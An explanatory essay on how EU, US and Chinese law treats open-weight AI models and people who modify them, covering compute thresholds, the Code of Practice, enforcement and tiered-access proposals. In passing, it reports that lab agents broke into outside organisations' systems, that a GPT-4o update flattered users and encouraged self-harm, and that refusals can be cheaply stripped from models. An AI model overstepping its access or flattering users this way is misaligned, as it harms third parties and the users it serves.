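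The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications) and the model can produce language, or make images or video from text. A model with about a billion parameters, trained on a large dataset, typically reaches that level. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the provider's duties:

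- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere.

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must attack these models in tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

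A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this exemption narrowly. The licence must let anyone use, alter and pass on the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or, as Meta's Llama licences have done, makes very large customers negotiate separately.

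The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, but a powerful model can fall below the compute threshold for presuming that risk. DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled the best closed models of its day, was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. R1 also reached the market before 2 August 2025, so its provider has until August 2027 to comply.

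### The one-third threshold

The Commission treats someone who alters another developer's model as a provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the alteration took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Take a model with 27 billion parameters whose training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels:

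1. The threshold is a third of 10<sup>24</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
2. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 27 billion × 10 million, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly 200,000.

The hobbyist would have to train on about two trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the original compute is unknown and the hobbyist can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations for a model without systemic risk. The fine-tuning would still use only about 1/20,000 of that compute. Editing the weights directly or merging two models may involve almost no training.

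The threshold makes sense for some of the Act's duties. A person who adds 10 million tokens to a model trained on trillions has little to report about training data. But the threshold is a poor measure of safety, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing and can greatly change what it will do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200.

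The Commission could try to argue that an uncensored version of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much compute the modification used. The guidelines aren't legally binding, their one-third figure is only indicative, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, and its FAQ presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether free or paid, so a hobbyist whose upload is unconnected to any business may fall outside it for that reason too.

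In practice, the Act's rules for general-purpose models place almost no duties on people who make uncensored models. Some responsibility stays with the original developer. The Commission shifts safety duties to large-scale modifiers because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should foresee smaller modifications, and the removal of refusals is easy to foresee.

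| | Documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of an ordinary general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer who qualifies for the open-source exemption | No | Yes | No |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modifier below the one-third threshold | No | No | No |
| Modifier above it | For the modification | For the modification | If the original has systemic risk |
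| Site that hosts other people's models | No | No | No |

### Other laws for makers and hosts

When a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the European Commission regards the developer, not the site, as the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the site must still let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and leaves it up. But a model that rarely refuses requests is not illegal in itself, so a report about one may give the site no legal reason to remove it. Removing the model also does not delete copies stored elsewhere.

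People who turn an uncensored model into a public service have more duties, because the Act has separate rules for finished AI systems. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that since 2 August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users they are talking to an AI. Generated content must carry machine-readable marks, although systems already on sale had until 2 December to add them. The ban on tools for non-consensual intimate images, which took effect on 2 December, also has no compute threshold.

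National authorities will do much of this work, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, which were due in August 2025. The 2026 amendments that added the ban also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged.

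Under a new EU product liability law, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. The law treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company selling access to an uncensored model could therefore face claims that the hobbyist who made it would not.

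Ordinary criminal law also applies to people who knowingly help others commit crimes, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove such intent from the release of a general-purpose model. Licences are another possible restraint, but a weak one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

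### The Code of Practice

Labs can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, covers the two hobbyist practices most relevant here, removing safeguards and connecting models to other software. Labs that sign it agree to consider how easily a model's safeguards can be removed and what tools the model can use. The safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, to a degree that depends on how the lab releases the model. Labs should also test the model with the kind of software that people are likely to connect to it.

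A lab that follows the Code therefore can't assess only the version of its model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window. But it can choose its own methods, and the Code doesn't require it to run the most popular uncensored versions or to test its model inside OpenClaw. The Code can require little of a lab after an open-weight release. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that such models are hard to monitor and emphasizes pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to businesses that build on them.

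Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still comply with the AI Act, but they have to show it in some other way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

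The AI Office used its powers for the first time on 24 August, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents providers and had found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

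The labs' own accidents soon drew much of the attention. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organizations' systems, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

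It is less clear that the Act covers such accidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test. The Act regulates models on the European market, but a lab may be testing one it hasn't released. The Commission's guidelines support its authority over such models, because they count everything from the start of the main training run as part of a model's life. However, they don't settle whether the Act applies if the lab never sells the model.

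By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter urging EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also calls for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about themselves, since the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations.

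There are no publicly known fines or recalls, and no publicly known actions under these rules against anyone for removing a model's refusals. The one-third threshold makes the lack of action over removed refusals unsurprising.

### The United States

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. The models it considered were much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so its finding is poor evidence about today's risks.

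In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order that set reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models. California then passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and has no exemption for open weights. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

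SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer, so it is somewhat unclear whether the law covers a hobbyist who modifies a model already above the compute threshold. But the penalties apply only to the large companies, and a 27-billion-parameter model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations used only a hundredth of the compute needed to be covered.

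In Congress, the debate has shifted from whether a model is open to where it comes from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report compares these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. It recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to compete with them.

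Those companies make substantial use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the committees found much of the use hard to track.

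The report combines several risks that call for different remedies. Dependence on a foreign supplier and hidden behaviour built in during training are reasons to worry about a model's origin. Running it on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the danger of sending user data to China but doesn't address either of these. Some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, which increases the dependence. (Such a clause would also probably cost the developer its open-source exemption in Europe.)

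Removable safeguards are a problem with any open-weight model, so replacing a Chinese model with an equally capable American one would not solve it. The committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the report, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also called the model the most capable open-weight one for cyber tasks so far.

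The committees also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of harm than a demonstration to lawmakers, but it doesn't show that the breaches depended on removing the model's refusals.

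Congress was already moving in the direction the report recommends. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation from September that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigators also examined whether American strategy leaves companies choosing between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the two chairmen will lose their chairmanships in January, and the recommendations may not advance.

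### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, regulate what services offered to the public in mainland China may produce, whether they are built on open or closed models. The measures exclude companies and researchers that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the measures focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on dangerous abilities that developers didn't intend.

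This is nearly the reverse of the European position. A hobbyist's uncensored chatbot could break Chinese content rules by discussing Tiananmen Square, even if it had no dangerous abilities and regardless of how much computing was used to modify it. The same hobbyist could modify a much more capable model at home without coming under these measures.

The Chinese government also promotes open release. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House committees see this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, China would be limiting distribution by capability, as many Western critics of open weights want their own governments to do.

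### Should the rules follow capability and distribution?

Toh and Jain argue that access to a model should be more limited the more capable it is, mainly because a developer gives up control of a model by publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this loss of control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and then went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

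Under Toh and Jain's proposal, small models for learning would remain open. More capable models for research and business might require registration, and only vetted organizations could use the most capable ones, through a controlled service. A public body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of application, and intended use and safety record, then assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicated.

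Autonomy is hard to assess before release because much of it comes from software that users add. A model that only answers questions at release may be running unattended with someone's passwords a week later. A regulator could assume that people will put every model in an agent loop, which would move many ordinary models into stricter tiers, or it could assess the model alone and overlook how people use it. Separate rules for agent software would avoid this choice, but that software is easy to copy too.

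Opponents of restricting open weights argue that it would harm research and competition. DeepSeek-R1's release allowed independent safety researchers to study a model close to the frontier. Open weights offer the privacy and control that r/LocalLLaMA's members value. They also let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and reduce users' dependence on a few suppliers. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

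The money at stake is harder to estimate. The same paper cites a finding that open-source software may eventually contribute about 2.2 per cent of national GDP, but acknowledges that studies of open-weight models are scarce. Open-source software includes the programs that run most of the internet, so its value is a poor guide to what the world would lose if a few of the most capable models stayed closed.

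Supporters of tiers reply that their rules would leave most models open. The history of hobbyist inventions partly supports them. Restrictions on frontier weights would not have prevented hobbyists from lengthening LLaMA's context window, since that model would now be in the lowest tier, or from building Auto-GPT and OpenClaw, which could run on closed models. Such restrictions could hinder safety research, however, because results from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. Vetted access could help researchers at known institutions, but a vetting committee would probably have rejected a pseudonymous developer working on erotic fiction.

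Opponents also argue that restrictions in one country only send users to another country's models. This is a serious objection to an American rule while Chinese companies keep publishing theirs. A country can restrict what its own businesses use, as the House report proposes, but that won't stop an attacker who downloads the model abroad. A delay can still help if software companies use it to repair flaws, though it helps less if they don't know which abilities are about to become public.

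The EU defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as they improve. A model that could break into a hospital's network can therefore fall below the standard when better models come out, even though it is still just as able to do so. A fixed standard would avoid this, but it would cover more models every year, eventually including ones that run on a laptop.

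The argument for regulating by capability is therefore strongest for the few models that are clearly better than anything already available at a task such as building cyberattacks or biological weapons. Publishing these models adds the most risk and is irreversible. For most other models, the benefits of openness are easier to demonstrate than the added danger. In both cases, the amount of computing a modifier used is a poor measure of the risk.

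### Do regulators act before or after large companies?

Regulators often learn about hobbyist practices early. The NTIA was examining open weights in 2024, and Chinese and Dutch authorities warned about OpenClaw roughly six months before Meta released Muse. Thousands of uncensored models were already online when the European Commission published its one-third threshold in July 2025. The Commission could have written a rule that covered them, but it chose one that exempts nearly everyone who modifies a model.

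Binding measures more often come after a large company is involved. The EU added its ban on undressing tools after Grok generated such images on a mass scale, although the tools had existed since 2019. The House committees investigated Chinese open-weight models once companies such as Airbnb were using them. The AI Office asked about agents after break-ins by the labs' own systems, not after the hobbyists' accidents with OpenClaw. Exceptions include the American law on intimate images, which Congress passed before the Grok scandal.

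Part of this delay is reasonable, because a rule for every experiment on a forum would mostly burden people who do no harm. Waiting also carries little risk when a company can switch a feature off, as xAI partly did with Grok. It is much riskier with published weights, because by the time a large company adopts a model, anyone who wants a copy already has one.

Regulators could learn more from hobbyists without imposing duties on them. When the AI Office evaluates an open-weight model, for example, it could also download and test the most popular uncensored versions, much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its refusals removed.
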